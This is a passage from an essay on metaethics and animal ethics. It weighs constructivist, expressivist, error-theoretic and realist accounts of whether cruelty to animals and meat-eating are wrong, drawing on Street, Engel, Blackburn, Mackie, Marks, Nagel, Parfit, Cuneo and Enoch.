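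Sharon Street's Humean constructivism belongs to this family. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) sets it out in detail before criticising it. Street thinks that things are valuable because people value them, and she rejects realism partly because of an evolutionary argument she presents in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (2006). Her positive theory begins with a person's standpoint, meaning everything that person takes to be a reason for anything, and adds the non-moral facts. According to the theory, a consideration is a reason for someone to do something if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons.

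The scrutiny has to follow rules, and these cannot be independent moral principles, or the theory would contain values that don't come from anyone's valuing. Street argues that the rules are part of what it is to value something. Suppose someone says that she absolutely must get home tonight, knows that the last train is the only way, and in full awareness sees no reason at all to catch it. Street would say that she doesn't really judge that she must get home, just as someone with no children is not a parent.

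On this view, people can be wrong about their own reasons in two ways. First, they can be mistaken about the facts. Street imagines a creature that values only its own survival and finds a plant it doesn't know is poisonous. The creature has a reason not to eat the plant, whatever it thinks. A shopper who believes that pigs feel nothing may be wrong about her reasons in the same way. Second, people can hold a value that fails by the standard of their other values. For example, the shopper might buy pork without a thought even though she thinks it shameful to profit from suffering she could not bear to watch.

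As in agent relativism, the standpoint that counts is that of the person being judged, so the campaigner in Delhi and the butcher in Kohima can really disagree about whether the butcher had a reason to spare the dog. Greif classes the theory as individual relativism because people's values differ and consistent reflection would not necessarily make them converge. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard think that anyone who values anything is committed to certain moral conclusions, but Street denies this.

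Greif also doubts that Street can allow for as much error as she claims. A smoker whose other values count decisively against smoking says "To hell with it!" and carries on. He may be underrating his health, or he may now value it less, and Greif finds nothing in the theory to distinguish the two. The same question arises about a vegetarian who orders bacon, but there is usually some evidence. If she feels ashamed the next morning, she probably still holds the value she acted against.

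Greif's objection about conflicting values is harder to answer. Street says people should reason from the values they hold most strongly. Someone who reasons from a weaker value may be irrational, but she is still valuing something, so this rule does not seem to be part of what valuing is. Without the rule, there may be no fact about what a person who loves pork and hates cruelty has most reason to eat.

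### An argument from beliefs people already hold

Engel (2000), in *The Immorality of Eating Meat*, argues against eating meat from premises that he expects his readers to accept already, including readers who think that humans matter far more than animals. He lists sixteen such beliefs and derives his conclusion from several different combinations of them. One line of argument goes as follows:

1. A world with less unnecessary suffering is better than a world with more.
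2. Many animals, including all vertebrates, can feel pain.
3. People ought to do what they reasonably can to avoid making the world worse.
4. Nearly all commercial animal farming causes animals intense suffering.
5. People in modern societies do not need meat, so this suffering is unnecessary.
6. Buying meat supports the farming, and people can easily eat something else.
7. Therefore, people in modern societies ought to stop buying and eating meat.

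Engel calls suffering "unnecessary" if it serves no greater good that would justify it. The pain of a root canal that saves a tooth is necessary in this sense. Few people would deny the first premise with that definition. Engel supports the second premise by pointing out that readers who mow their lawns without a qualm would never trim their dog's legs. He also borrows Harman's example of hoodlums who pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. Nobody who takes the example seriously doubts that the cat feels pain or that what the hoodlums do is wrong. The third premise is deliberately modest, since it doesn't require anyone to make the world better.

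Engel supports the fourth premise by describing American farms of the 1990s. Farmers chained veal calves by the neck in crates too narrow to turn around in, and kept pigs on bare concrete slats. Workers cut off the beaks of chickens with a hot blade and castrated animals without anaesthetic. By his count, Americans slaughtered 8.35 billion animals in 1997, about 7.9 billion of them chickens.

A critic could object that this leaves out animals that live well and die painlessly. Engel replies that the critic would still have to give up over ninety per cent of the meat people eat, and that "free range" farms carry out many of the same mutilations. He also appeals to another of the sixteen beliefs, that it is worse, other things being equal, to kill a sentient animal than to kill a plant. But someone can accept that and still think that a good dinner justifies killing an animal painlessly. The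 argument is much stronger against causing pain than against killing, so it applies to most meat but not all.

The fifth premise needs more defence, because suffering could serve some good other than survival. Engel first considers health, citing the American Dietetic Association's 1997 position that appropriately planned vegetarian diets are healthful and nutritionally adequate. He also argues, on less secure evidence, that meat is bad for people. In one study, men who ate eggs and dairy but no meat died of coronary heart disease at a rate 61 per cent below that of Californians in general. But the men were Seventh-day Adventists, whose church also discourages smoking and drinking. The argument requires only that people can eat adequately without meat.

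Engel then turns to taste. If beef tacos would give someone ten units of pleasure and bean tostadas nine, the animal's suffering gives her only one extra unit. Engel thinks she doesn't believe that human pleasure always outweighs animal suffering, since she doesn't think the hoodlums' fun could justify burning the cat. Still, people may mean different things by "unnecessary". Carruthers observes that everyone condemns making animals suffer for no good reason, but that some would allow it for testing detergents and others only for important medical experiments. A reader may agree with Engel's first premise but count many more reasons as good than he does.

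One objection to the sixth premise is that one shopper's choice may not change how many pigs farmers raise. Engel can reply with another belief from his list, that people should not support or encourage unnecessary cruelty. Paying for cruelty supports it, even if the farmer would not notice the loss of one customer.

None of this requires objective moral truths. Engel says in a footnote that his argument has no force for people who lack the beliefs it starts from. If Street is right, a reader whose strongest values include those beliefs has a reason to stop buying most meat, even if she has never noticed that reason. A cultural relativist could take the same premises from a society's code, and an expressivist such as Simon Blackburn could treat the argument as a call for more coherent attitudes. Engel also exempts indigenous peoples who must eat meat to survive, so his argument doesn't apply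 to the Arctic seal hunter.

A reader who dislikes the conclusion could reject a premise instead. Engel answers that people cannot simply choose to stop believing that animals feel pain, that other combinations of their beliefs would still lead to the conclusion, and that giving up meat would disturb fewer of their beliefs than giving up several premises. But changing one belief can weaken most of these combinations at once. A writer on Econlib, responding to a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer, points out that if animal suffering is only slightly bad, an enormous amount of it need not be enormously bad. Someone who accepts this view of animal suffering should probably be less troubled by the burning cat than most people are. Engel (2016), in *The Commonsense Case for Ethical Vegetarianism*, uses examples to show that everyone gives animals some direct moral consideration.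 This is plausible of nearly everyone, but people differ over how much consideration animals deserve.

### A consistent person who does not care

A diner might give animals no moral weight even though she has visited the farm and the slaughterhouse and reasons impeccably. She would not burn a cat, but only because it would upset the neighbours. If someone asks her why human pain matters and a pig's does not, she says that she cares about people and has never cared about pain as such. Engel's argument gives her no reason to change her diet, and on Street's theory neither does the pig's suffering.

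Philosophers usually discuss a more alarming character, an ideally coherent Caligula who aims to make others suffer as much as possible. Greif traces the example to Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. If this Caligula has his facts right and his values are consistent, Street's theory implies that he has most reason to torture people. Prinz's theory has the slightly different implication that "Caligula acts wrongly" is true when his victims say it, and "I act rightly" is true when he says it.

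Street accepts the implication. In a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", she argues that such characters seem obviously mistaken only because people have not imagined them in enough detail. The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disputes her defence, gives one such detailed version. The man books an agonising operation for Tuesday, and at midnight his preferences change and he regrets it. He then resembles several people in conflict more than one person with a silly preference. Likewise, a perfectly coherent Caligula would be unlike any actual tyrant. He would have no shame or affection that counted against his cruelty, and it is hard to say what mistake he would be making.

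Saying that he makes no mistake does not oblige anyone to leave him alone. Other people have their own reasons to lock him up, and people who care about pigs have reasons to outlaw the farms that supply the diner. Telling him or the diner that they are mistaken would not move them. But, as Lomasky said of Harman's gangster, a remark can be pointless and still be true.

Critics take the same implication to refute the theory. Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, argues that personal values cannot account for the authority of moral claims. People who witness a cruel act think that the person doing it has a reason to stop, whatever his attitudes. Greif raises a related problem about regret. If a former member of the Ku Klux Klan had his facts right and held no values that counted decisively against his racism at the time, Street's theory implies that he had no conclusive reason not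 to join, so he is mistaken in now thinking that he did. The same would hold for a man who once ran dogfights and is now appalled by what he did to the dogs.

Street can explain why a woman who cares about pigs should refuse the pill that removes disapproval. The woman wants pigs not to suffer, and after taking the pill she would buy pork. But suppose someone slips it into her coffee, and it removes every value she had that counted against the farms. On Street's theory, she would then have no reason to avoid pork for the pigs' sake. Many people who care about pigs would say that she still has that reason but can no longer see it.

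How far this counts against Street depends on how confident one is that these people are making a mistake. Most people are more confident that Caligula has a reason to stop than they are in any theory of reasons, so they can reasonably reject a theory that denies it. Fewer are as confident about the diner, and some would reject Street's verdict on Caligula but accept the same verdict on the diner. To use the diner as a counterexample, an objectivist has to argue that her indifference to pigs is itself a mistake, and can't do so by pointing to an inconsistency in her attitudes, because they are consistent.

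## Condemning cruelty without moral facts

Relativists and realists both look for facts that could make "killing pigs is wrong" true, such as facts about a society's code, one person's values or a moral order independent of both. Expressivists and error theorists don't look for such facts. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, thinks people can keep saying the sentence and even call it true, whereas error theorists think anyone who says it is mistaken. The American philosopher Joel Marks, an error theorist, stopped saying it but continued campaigning for animals.

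### Kicking dogs

Expressivists hold that "kicking dogs for fun is wrong" expresses disapproval without reporting it, as a groan expresses pain. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, concluded that moral judgements are neither true nor false. Blackburn thinks this fits badly with how people talk. They say it is true that kicking dogs is wrong, draw conclusions from that claim, and think kicking dogs would be wrong whatever anybody thought. He tries to show that expressivists can do all of this too, a programme he calls quasi-realism.

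The hardest technical problem is explaining how people draw conclusions from moral judgements. In the interview *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy* (Blackburn and Dall´Agnol, 2002), Blackburn recalls an argument that Peter Geach published in 1965. People can say "if kicking dogs is wrong, then paying someone to kick them is wrong" without disapproving of either, but "if boo to kicking dogs, then boo to paying someone to kick them" makes no sense. In *An Ethical Dialogue*, Blackburn answers that people use sentences like the first to test whether their attitudes fit together, and to point out the clash when someone disapproves of the kicking but happily pays for it. Critics object that accepting the "if" sentence and its first half but denying the second half is a mistake in logic, which seems a different failing from having attitudes that clash.

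On the deflationary theory of truth, anyone prepared to say that kicking dogs is wrong can also say that this judgement is true.

If moral judgements only express attitudes, it may seem that kicking dogs would be fine in a world where everyone enjoyed it. In *Blackburn's Wittgenstein*, Hossein Khani sets out the answer Blackburn gave in *Spreading the Word* (1984). For an expressivist, someone who says it would be right to kick dogs if people felt differently is also expressing an attitude. It is a strange one, because she endorses using people's feelings about kicking dogs to decide whether it is wrong. Blackburn thinks she should consult the facts about the dog. In his view, kicking is wrong because it is cruel and causes pain, and those facts ought to produce disapproval. Dogs would feel the same pain in a world that applauded the kicking, so a person who disapproves for these reasons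 condemns it there as well.

Blackburn therefore treats "it would be wrong even if we all approved" as a moral judgement about what people should and should not take into account when they form their attitudes, not as a description of a moral reality independent of those attitudes. This lets him answer the case of the pill that removes a woman's disapproval of killing pigs. If she then says that killing them is not wrong, Blackburn can say that she is mistaken, because the pill does not change what killing does to the pigs.

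Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, doubts Blackburn's view that people are making a moral judgement when they say moral truth does not depend on what anyone thinks. Sun imagines a catastrophe that changes every moral view held by a group of people who used to accept this claim. So long as they take their new views seriously, most of us would say that they still accept it, which would be odd if it were one of the moral views that changed. Sun adds that people without philosophical training often object to expressivism because it makes morality depend on minds, so they seem to mean more than a moral judgement. This is a good reason to think that Blackburn has misdescribed ordinary speech, but not a reason to give up the attitude he recommends. A person who accepts everything Sun says can still judge the kicking of a dog by the pain it causes.

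Blackburn's example is an easy one, since hardly anyone defends kicking dogs for fun. Quasi-realism is a theory about what people are doing when they make moral judgements, so it doesn't imply that killing animals is wrong or that it isn't. It does help explain why people are surer of some moral judgements than of others. In his interview with Dall´Agnol, Blackburn says he knows that people shouldn't be unkind to children, but only believes that there should be a minimum wage, because an economist might change his mind. On his view, people who claim to know something are partly signalling that they can't take seriously the prospect of a good argument against it. In this sense, many people could say they know it is wrong to kick a dog for fun, but only believe it is wrong to kill a pig painlessly.

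### Whether this is relativism

The campaigner in Delhi and the butcher in Kohima each express an attitude to killing dogs, and each can call their own judgement true and the other's false. If no moral facts support either judgement, this looks very much like appraiser relativism.

Blackburn calls relativism a "mirage". He argues that a person who has settled on a view thinks that those who reject it are wrong, and that she backs away from her view if she adds that they have their own truth. In *Truth: A Guide*, he imagines a dispute about fox hunting with a man called Genghis. A relativist interrupts to say that dark forces have led one of them to approve of hunting and the other to disapprove. Blackburn replies that they would then have to ask which of these forces to be proud of, which is much the same question as whether to ban fox hunting, so the relativist has briefly changed the subject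 without adding anything to the dispute.

This reply does distinguish the two theories. Appraiser relativists struggle to explain how the campaigner and the butcher disagree at all. On Blackburn's view, they disagree because they have opposing attitudes to the same killing, and the campaigner can say without qualification that the butcher is wrong.

But the butcher can say the same about her, and a critic will ask whether anything favours the campaigner besides the fact that she is the one speaking. Blackburn would say that the dog's suffering does. He would be saying this as someone who already cares about dogs, but he thinks nobody can reach a verdict without using the parts of the mind that reach verdicts. An objectivist also wants a reasonable and informed butcher to be able to see the point, which Blackburn does not promise. The expressivist in his dialogue says that a swindler who empties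 people's bank accounts has a fault of the heart, not the head. So quasi-realism is not relativism, but it offers little comfort to people who dislike relativism for giving them no way to show the butcher that he is mistaken.

Björnsson notes in *Quasi-Realism, Absolutism, and Judgment-Internal Correctness Conditions* that relativists have also used Blackburn's quasi-realist strategy to make sense of moral truth that doesn't depend on the judge's attitudes, and that its success would make the traditional distinctions between these theories less clear. A relativist's standards might require her to consider the dog and ignore what people feel about kicking it. Relative to those standards, kicking the dog would be wrong even if she approved, so accepting that claim does not by itself distinguish her view from Blackburn's.

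Blackburn can reject relativism without dismissing everyone who disagrees with him. In *After relativism*, he writes that the skill lies in knowing when to take other voices into account and when to regret and discount them. The campaigner can probably discount a man who kicks dogs for fun, but she has more reason to listen to people in Nagaland, who can tell her what the practice means to them and how the dogs die.

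### Mackie's argument from queerness

According to J. L. Mackie's error theory, someone who says that kicking dogs is wrong means that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie argued that no moral facts give people such reasons, partly because moral codes vary and partly because such facts would be, in his word, "queer".

Mackie argued that objective values, if they existed, would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. A vet can establish that a kicked dog has a broken rib, a racing heart and a fear of boots. Someone who doesn't care about dogs can know all of this and still wonder what it has to do with him. If the kick were objectively wrong, its wrongness would have to differ from everything the vet measures, because it would include a demand that applied to him whether or not he cared.

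Knowing about such values would be just as strange. People find out about ribs and heartbeats by looking, listening, measuring and inferring, and none of these methods seems to detect a demand. Mackie concluded that people would need a faculty of moral intuition unlike all their other ways of knowing. He also asked how the kick's cruelty could make it wrong, since the wrongness doesn't follow from the cruelty by logic alone, and cruelty doesn't cause wrongness as a boot causes a bruise. Mackie thought it simpler to suppose that people see the cruelty, respond with disapproval, and mistake their response for a feature of the kick.

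This argument works by comparison, so its strength depends on whether values really are so unusual. Mackie thought the best reply was to point to other things that the senses do not obviously detect, such as numbers and necessity, and he hoped that philosophers could account for these without special faculties. Reasons for belief are a more troublesome comparison. The vet's X-ray gives the dog's owner a reason to believe that the rib is broken, even if he would rather not believe it. If a reason that applies to people regardless of their wishes is too queer to exist, then so is this one, and so is any reason to believe Mackie's conclusion. An error theorist can reply that the X-ray merely makes the break very probable, and that talk of reasons adds nothing. That reply raises the question of why a similar account could not work for cruelty.

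Mackie attributes an error to ordinary speakers, but Blackburn thinks their moral talk is in good order and that philosophers make the error when they demand some special fact behind it. If Sun is right about what ordinary speakers mean, Mackie has the stronger argument, because the speakers themselves seem to want moral judgements to express more than an attitude. Blackburn remarks in a note to the dialogue that Mackie still went on moralising quite cheerfully.

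### An animal advocate without morality

In *Amoral Animal Rights*, Marks explains that he used to be a Kantian who disagreed with Kant about animals. Kant held that people must never treat one another merely as means, but he thought this protection covers only beings rational enough to be moral. Marks argued that it covers every being that values things. A precious vase matters only because somebody values it, whereas a cat's pain is bad to the cat whether or not anybody values her. He concluded that people have duties to cats even though cats have none to people.

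Soon after working this out, Marks came to believe that there is no such thing as morality. His first main reason is that the best theory of the world doesn't need morality and can explain why people believe in it. His second is that well-informed people would prefer to live without that belief, because it makes them angry, hypocritical and unwilling to compromise. Marks (2013) defends this position at book length in *Ethics without Morals*, which includes a chapter on animals. Meacham's review, *Ethics Without Morals by Joel Marks*, reports several arguments close to Mackie's, including the argument that a morality built into nature would consist of commands that nobody had issued.

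Marks replaces morality with what he calls desirism, which means working out what you want after research and reflection, and then how to get it. He found that he still wanted people to leave animals alone. That would mean an end to animal farming, animal experiments, zoos, the pet industry and hunting, with possible exceptions for true hunting cultures. First Things' *Rejecting "Right and Wrong"* quotes an essay in which he says that he used to think animal agriculture was wrong, but now just dislikes it very much and wants it to stop. He is a vegan because he doesn't want to be complicit in treating sentient beings as things, though he accepts that another desire might occasionally outweigh this one. When asked to justify his diet, he says that a preference based on true or rationally held beliefs has all the justification it could have.

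His advocacy consists largely of giving people information. He recommends books and films about animals' emotional lives, their treatment on farms and in laboratories, and the environmental damage that farming does. He also points people to recipes and to evidence that they can live without animal products. He sets an example, and he supports laws that would give animals legal rights. In his view, animals can have legal rights without having moral rights, because elected legislatures create legal rights. Whether campaigners should press for abolition or for larger cages then depends mostly on which would help animals more.

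Marks is less clear about whether an advocate may use moral arguments that she thinks are false. He says he would prefer honesty to prevail even if that delayed the liberation of animals. But he also allows that an amoralist may want to rely partly on moral and religious appeals, since many voters hold moral and religious beliefs and a law needs a majority. An advocate can make such appeals honestly if she argues, as Engel does, from beliefs the audience already holds, and says openly that she doesn't share them. It would be dishonest to tell voters that slaughter is a sin without admitting that she doesn't believe in sin.

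The bioethicist Wesley J. Smith, writing in First Things, objects that Marks has in effect permitted everything. Marks had compared morality to law on an island with no legislature, where nothing is illegal and nothing is legal either. Smith replies that if nothing is illegal, then everything is legal. He is right if "legal" just means "not forbidden by law". But people who say that farmers have a right to kill pigs usually mean that others ought not to stop them, and Marks denies that as well. Smith makes a better point when he adds that Marks could as easily have embraced hatred. Nothing in desirism rules this out, and Marks says that he "just happens" to want what he wants for animals.

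Timothy Schroeder's review of *Ethics Without Morals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different difficulty. If people gave up morality but still cared about animals, they would gain only modest relief from guilt and anger. Schroeder expects that he would still feel bad about having eaten factory-farmed chickens. If people gained a great deal of relief, it would be partly because they no longer cared much about things like animal suffering. Marks wants people to have the relief and keep caring. His own life suggests that one person can do both, and Schroeder found the chapter on animals less heated because it lacked moral language. But an advocate for pigs would still want to know how giving up morality would affect people who cared less to begin with.

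### The farmer who knows the facts

Suppose a pig farmer has read the books, watched the films and knows what his pigs feel. Like the diner who has never cared about pain as such, he is consistent and unmoved. Marks admits that such people exist, and that someone might want to kill animals after observing them closely, whether for food or for the pleasure of hunting.

Marks can tell this farmer that he wants him to stop, that the pigs would be better off, and that customers may leave or the law may change. He can also look for some other desire that the farming frustrates, such as the farmer's wish for his children's respect. He cannot say that the farmer ought to stop or owes the pigs anything. Meacham complains that Marks tells people to pursue their considered desires without telling them what is worth desiring, and the farmer's case shows why this matters. Meacham suggests that people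 should desire whatever helps them flourish, but that would not protect the pigs either if the farmer is flourishing.

Marks may not even be able to call the farmer foolish for acting against his own desires. Schroeder argues that "do what best satisfies your considered desires" is a universal command that nobody can escape, so Marks has tacitly assumed something like a morality. In *Amoral Animal Rights*, Marks gives up "ought" even here, and says only what an informed and reflective person *would* do, other things being equal. This avoids the objection, but it leaves him making predictions instead of giving advice.

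Blackburn can also tell the farmer that he is wrong, that he is callous, and that he would still be wrong if the whole country agreed with him. This is unlikely to change the farmer's mind, but a realist who told him that he had overlooked a moral fact would probably do no better. Such judgements matter more to other people. Blackburn thinks it is important that people share their revulsion at atrocities, because this is their best defence against future ones, and calling a practice wrong is one way to ask others to share that revulsion.

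BioEdge reports Marks's view that abandoning morality is the only way to settle disputes over animal welfare. Abandoning it might make the disputes calmer, but the farmer and the advocate would still want incompatible things, and Marks says politics has to resolve whatever education and discussion do not. Pigs cannot vote, so their desires affect the result only through people who care about them. If most voters know how the pigs live and still prefer cheap pork, Marks can keep trying to change what they want, but he cannot say they have decided wrongly.

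## Moral realism: cruelty as wrong whatever anyone thinks

Moral realists, unlike Marks, can say that well-informed voters who choose cheap pork may be deciding wrongly, because realists believe that moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants. According to Kantymir, the British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people discover these truths, as mathematicians discover proofs, rather than invent them, as novelists invent characters.

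The philosopher David Enoch defends a particularly strong version of moral realism, which he calls Robust Realism. It holds that moral truths are perfectly objective and cannot be reduced to facts about nature or psychology. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that realism requires only some truths of this kind. A realist can therefore think that torturing a dog is wrong everywhere and that some other values are local to a culture. Enoch also argues that moral disagreement gives almost no reason to reject realism.

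### Surer of the cruelty than of the theory

One argument for moral facts starts from a claim that hardly anyone doubts, that it is wrong to torture a dog for fun. If the error theory were true, nothing would be wrong, including this. Therefore the error theory is false. Philosophers call this a Moorean argument, after G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his two hands.

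Error theorists may complain that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Michael Huemer replies in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005) that they could face the same complaint. They might argue, for example, that good and bad would have to motivate every rational being, that nothing could do this, and that good and bad therefore don't exist. Someone who starts from the badness of pain will deny that both premises are true. Since both arguments are valid, Huemer thinks people should prefer the one with the more plausible premises. He finds the claim that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain far more obvious than the claim that nothing could motivate every rational being.

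Sampson, in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, compares this with Zeno's argument that nothing moves, because moving would mean completing infinitely many tasks. Most people can't say exactly where Zeno went wrong, but they are right to go on believing that cars move. Sampson adds that the test is how confident people ought to be in a premise, so nobody can win the argument just by being stubborn.

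McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, doubts that moral certainties are as secure as Moore's certainty that he has hands. Hardly anyone outside philosophy denies that the external world exists, and giving up that belief would overturn most of what people believe, including science. But plenty of people who have never studied philosophy say that there is no moral truth, and someone who gave up every moral belief could still trust physics and her own eyes. Moral beliefs are also easier to explain away. People adjust them to excuse what they already want to do, as when a union leader changes his views after a promotion to management. McPherson claims only that there are enough credible explanations of this kind to make moral certainties less secure, not that any of them is correct.

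These explanations fit some beliefs about animals better than others. Someone who eats pork every day has an obvious motive to believe that killing pigs is fine, but few people gain anything by believing it is wrong to torture a dog. An error theorist would have to explain the second belief another way, perhaps by evolved sympathy.

Scarfone (2021), in *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments*, objects that Moorean arguments come too late in the debate. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent, but once the prosecution has produced its evidence, the defence can't just repeat the presumption. Likewise, people may presume that some things are wrong, but once someone gives a serious argument to the contrary, they have to answer it. This objection seems too strict when the opposing argument relies on a premise as doubtful as "nothing could motivate every rational being", since pointing out that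 a premise is doubtful is a way of answering. It is fairer when the error theorist offers an explanation of why people would feel certain even if nothing were wrong, because their certainty is then what is in dispute.

The argument also doesn't establish the realist claim that the wrongness of torturing a dog is independent of everyone's attitudes. Blackburn agrees that it is wrong and would be wrong even if everyone approved, and relativists can say that it is wrong by the standards they accept. The argument is still a good one against Mackie and Marks.

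### Pain in the next bed

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a fuller account of why pain matters in "The Limits of Objectivity" (1980), published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. He distinguishes agent-relative reasons, which refer back to the person who has them, from agent-neutral reasons, which don't. A person's reason to want something because it is in her own interest is agent-relative. If the fact that something would reduce the misery in the world gives anyone a reason to want it, that reason is agent-neutral. Most people accept that a woman with a headache has a reason to take an aspirin. Nagel asks whether her pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, or only her.

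Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands why his own pain is a reason for him to have a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain is a reason for the neighbour to have one, but asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want anything. Nagel calls the question crazy. The neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and that gives him a reason. If pain gave reasons only to the sufferer, people would have to believe that each of them has a reason to take something for a headache, but that there is no reason for any of them to have it.

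Nagel admits that he has not proved this and that denying it would not be a contradiction. He thinks denying it would be unreasonable, like preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, an example he takes from David Hume. To Mackie's complaint that objective values would be queer, Nagel answers that the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone able to view the world objectively has a reason to want the pain to stop, not a mysterious extra property. When they discussed the lecture, Mackie objected that nobody needs such reasons to explain anything that happens, so there is no cause to believe in them. Nagel replied that this begs the question, because a claim about what people have reason to do is not meant to explain events.

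This account covers animals much more easily than any theory based on agreement. Anyone who can step back and consider the pain has a reason to stop it, even if the one suffering can't reflect in this way. A pig with a burn wants the pain to stop as directly as a person does, and needs no training to want it. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel describes the objective attitude to a pain as the thought that it "ought not to go on, whoever is having it". In *Mind and Cosmos*, he explicitly extends this to other creatures, holding that the suffering an act will cause them counts against doing it.

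Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that Nagel infers "bad for everyone" too quickly from "equally awful". The neighbour's pain may be as awful for him as the man's pain is for the man, but this doesn't show that its awfulness gives anyone else reasons. Similarly, other people's children matter as much to them as a mother's children do to her, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to love theirs.

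Carlson is right that the conclusion needs a further premise. How much this helps a person who is indifferent to animals depends on what else she believes. The consistent diner has never cared about pigs, but she does care about other people's pain. If she also thinks that strangers' pain gives her a reason to help, whatever she feels, she already accepts that pain can give reasons to someone who isn't feeling it, and she has to explain why a pig's pain can't do the same. If she thinks that strangers' pain matters only because she cares about strangers, Nagel can't show that she is being inconsistent. He can only say that she is failing to see a reason that exists.

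### Parfit and future agony

Parfit used pain to argue against theories such as Street's, on which a person's reasons depend on what she values. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out what Parfit called the Agony Argument. A man knows that he will be in agony next week unless he acts to prevent it but, even after ideal deliberation, has no desire now to avoid it. If reasons come only from present desires, he has no reason to prevent the agony. Parfit thought that the man clearly does have a reason, so theories that base all reasons on desires are false.

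Sobel agrees that the man has a reason but thinks a subjectivist can explain it. When next week comes, the man will desperately want the agony to stop. Subjectivists can add the principle that if someone will have a reason to get something later, he has a reason now to help bring it about. Under this principle, people must take account of what they will care about, but they don't have to care about anything in particular. If Parfit insists that a theory with such a principle is no longer subjectivism, Sobel advises subjectivists to keep the theory and give up the name.

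Sobel's reply is a good defence of subjectivism, but the principle only makes a person's future reasons count as reasons for her now. The diner will never experience the pig's agony herself, so it still gives her no reason. The Agony Argument doesn't give her one either, because it concerns a person's own agony. Parfit also needs Nagel's claim that it does not matter whose agony it is.

Parfit thought that people know by intuition that suffering is bad in itself, but Kantymir finds intuition a problematic basis for moral knowledge. Parfit also tried to show that Nietzsche did not disagree with him. Janaway, in *Attitudes to suffering*, argues that Nietzsche did reject the claim that suffering is bad in itself for the sufferer. If a careful thinker can lack the intuition, it is less clear that others should rely on it. However, Nietzsche's view is more plausible for an artist who makes something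 of her suffering than for a pig in a crate.

### Norms of belief

Mackie's argument from queerness ran into trouble with reasons for belief, which also seem to apply to people whatever they wish. Cuneo, in *The Normative Web* (2007), built an argument for realism on this comparison:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, which are facts about which beliefs are justified, irrational or supported by reasons.
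2. There are epistemic facts.
3. Therefore, there are moral facts.

In an interview with 3:16 AM, Cuneo defends the second premise by arguing that anyone who denies it must accept the drastic conclusion that no belief could be irrational or justified.

Critics mostly attack the first premise. Rutten (2010), in *On Cuneo's Defence of the Parity Premise*, finds Cuneo's defence of it inadequate. Chris Heathwood proposes a difference between moral and epistemic facts, which *Defending the Moral\Epistemic Parity* describes and tries to answer. A person can know everything about how a dog was killed and still sensibly ask whether killing it was wrong, which suggests that wrongness is something beyond those facts. Heathwood thinks the corresponding question about belief is not open in the same way. If someone knows that the evidence makes it overwhelmingly likely that dogs feel pain, there may be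 no further question about whether believing it is reasonable. Epistemic facts might then be ordinary facts about evidence and probability, and they could exist even if moral facts did not.

Another possible difference is that people disagree more about morality. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports Cuneo's answer, that people also disagree deeply about human nature and about whether religious beliefs are credible. That is a fair answer, but Heathwood's objection doesn't depend on disagreement. Cuneo's argument works best against people who think no reason could apply to someone regardless of his wishes, and less well against those with a separate complaint about morality. It also doesn't show which moral facts there are, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that animals don't matter.

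### A stray dog and a choice of restaurant

Enoch (2011), in *Taking Morality Seriously*, offers two arguments for realism, one from impartiality and one from deliberation. Andrew Sepielli explains and criticises both in a review of the book. The argument from impartiality compares two disagreements. If two friends want to eat at different restaurants, neither should insist. They could toss a coin, or go to one now and the other next year. But if they find a stray dog, and one wants to look after it until they find its owner while the other wants to torture it, the first should not toss a coin or agree to torture the dog a little. Enoch thinks that if morality depended on people's preferences, the disagreement about the dog would call for the same kind of compromise as the one about restaurants. Since it doesn't, he concludes that morality does not depend on preferences.

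Sepielli replies that Enoch leaves out the dog. An impartial solution has to consider everyone affected, and the dog's interest in not being tortured is far stronger than either friend's interest in getting his way. The would-be torturer's preference might count for nothing, because impartiality can require people to consider everyone without requiring them to respect every taste. Sepielli also thinks expressivists escape the argument, since they don't have to say that feelings make acts right or wrong.

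This seems to be the right explanation of why nobody should compromise over the dog. It assumes that the dog counts morally, and a subjectivist who uses it has to say that this, too, depends on someone's attitudes, which she can do without contradiction. In a footnote, Sepielli credits Devlin Russell with observing that even a simple subjectivist may just want to be flexible about restaurants and stubborn about dogs. Many people will find that a poor explanation, but mostly because they already reject subjectivism.

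Enoch's other argument is about deliberation. The Naga student who goes home to a feast of dog meat wants to find out what she should do, not predict what she will do. As Nagel also observed, she assumes that the answer doesn't depend on her reaching it. Physicists believe in electrons because their explanations require them. Enoch argues that deliberation likewise requires objective reasons, and that since creatures like us can't give up deliberating, we are justified in believing such reasons exist.

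Sepielli compares the sense that there is a right answer to the way a straight stick looks bent in water. Someone who knows the stick is straight still sees it as bent, but she isn't committed to believing that it is. His deeper worry is that needing a belief is not evidence for it. A castaway may need to believe there is land ahead in order to keep rowing, but her need is not evidence of land. Enoch answers that explanation is in no better position, since people trust it only because they cannot help explaining things. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, rejects this analogy between the need to explain and the need to deliberate. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, bases a new version of Enoch's argument on what successful inquirers need, partly to avoid making the justification of belief too practical. The castaway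 is still a problem for Enoch's own version unless he can show why a need to deliberate should be a guide to what exists.

### Equal consideration

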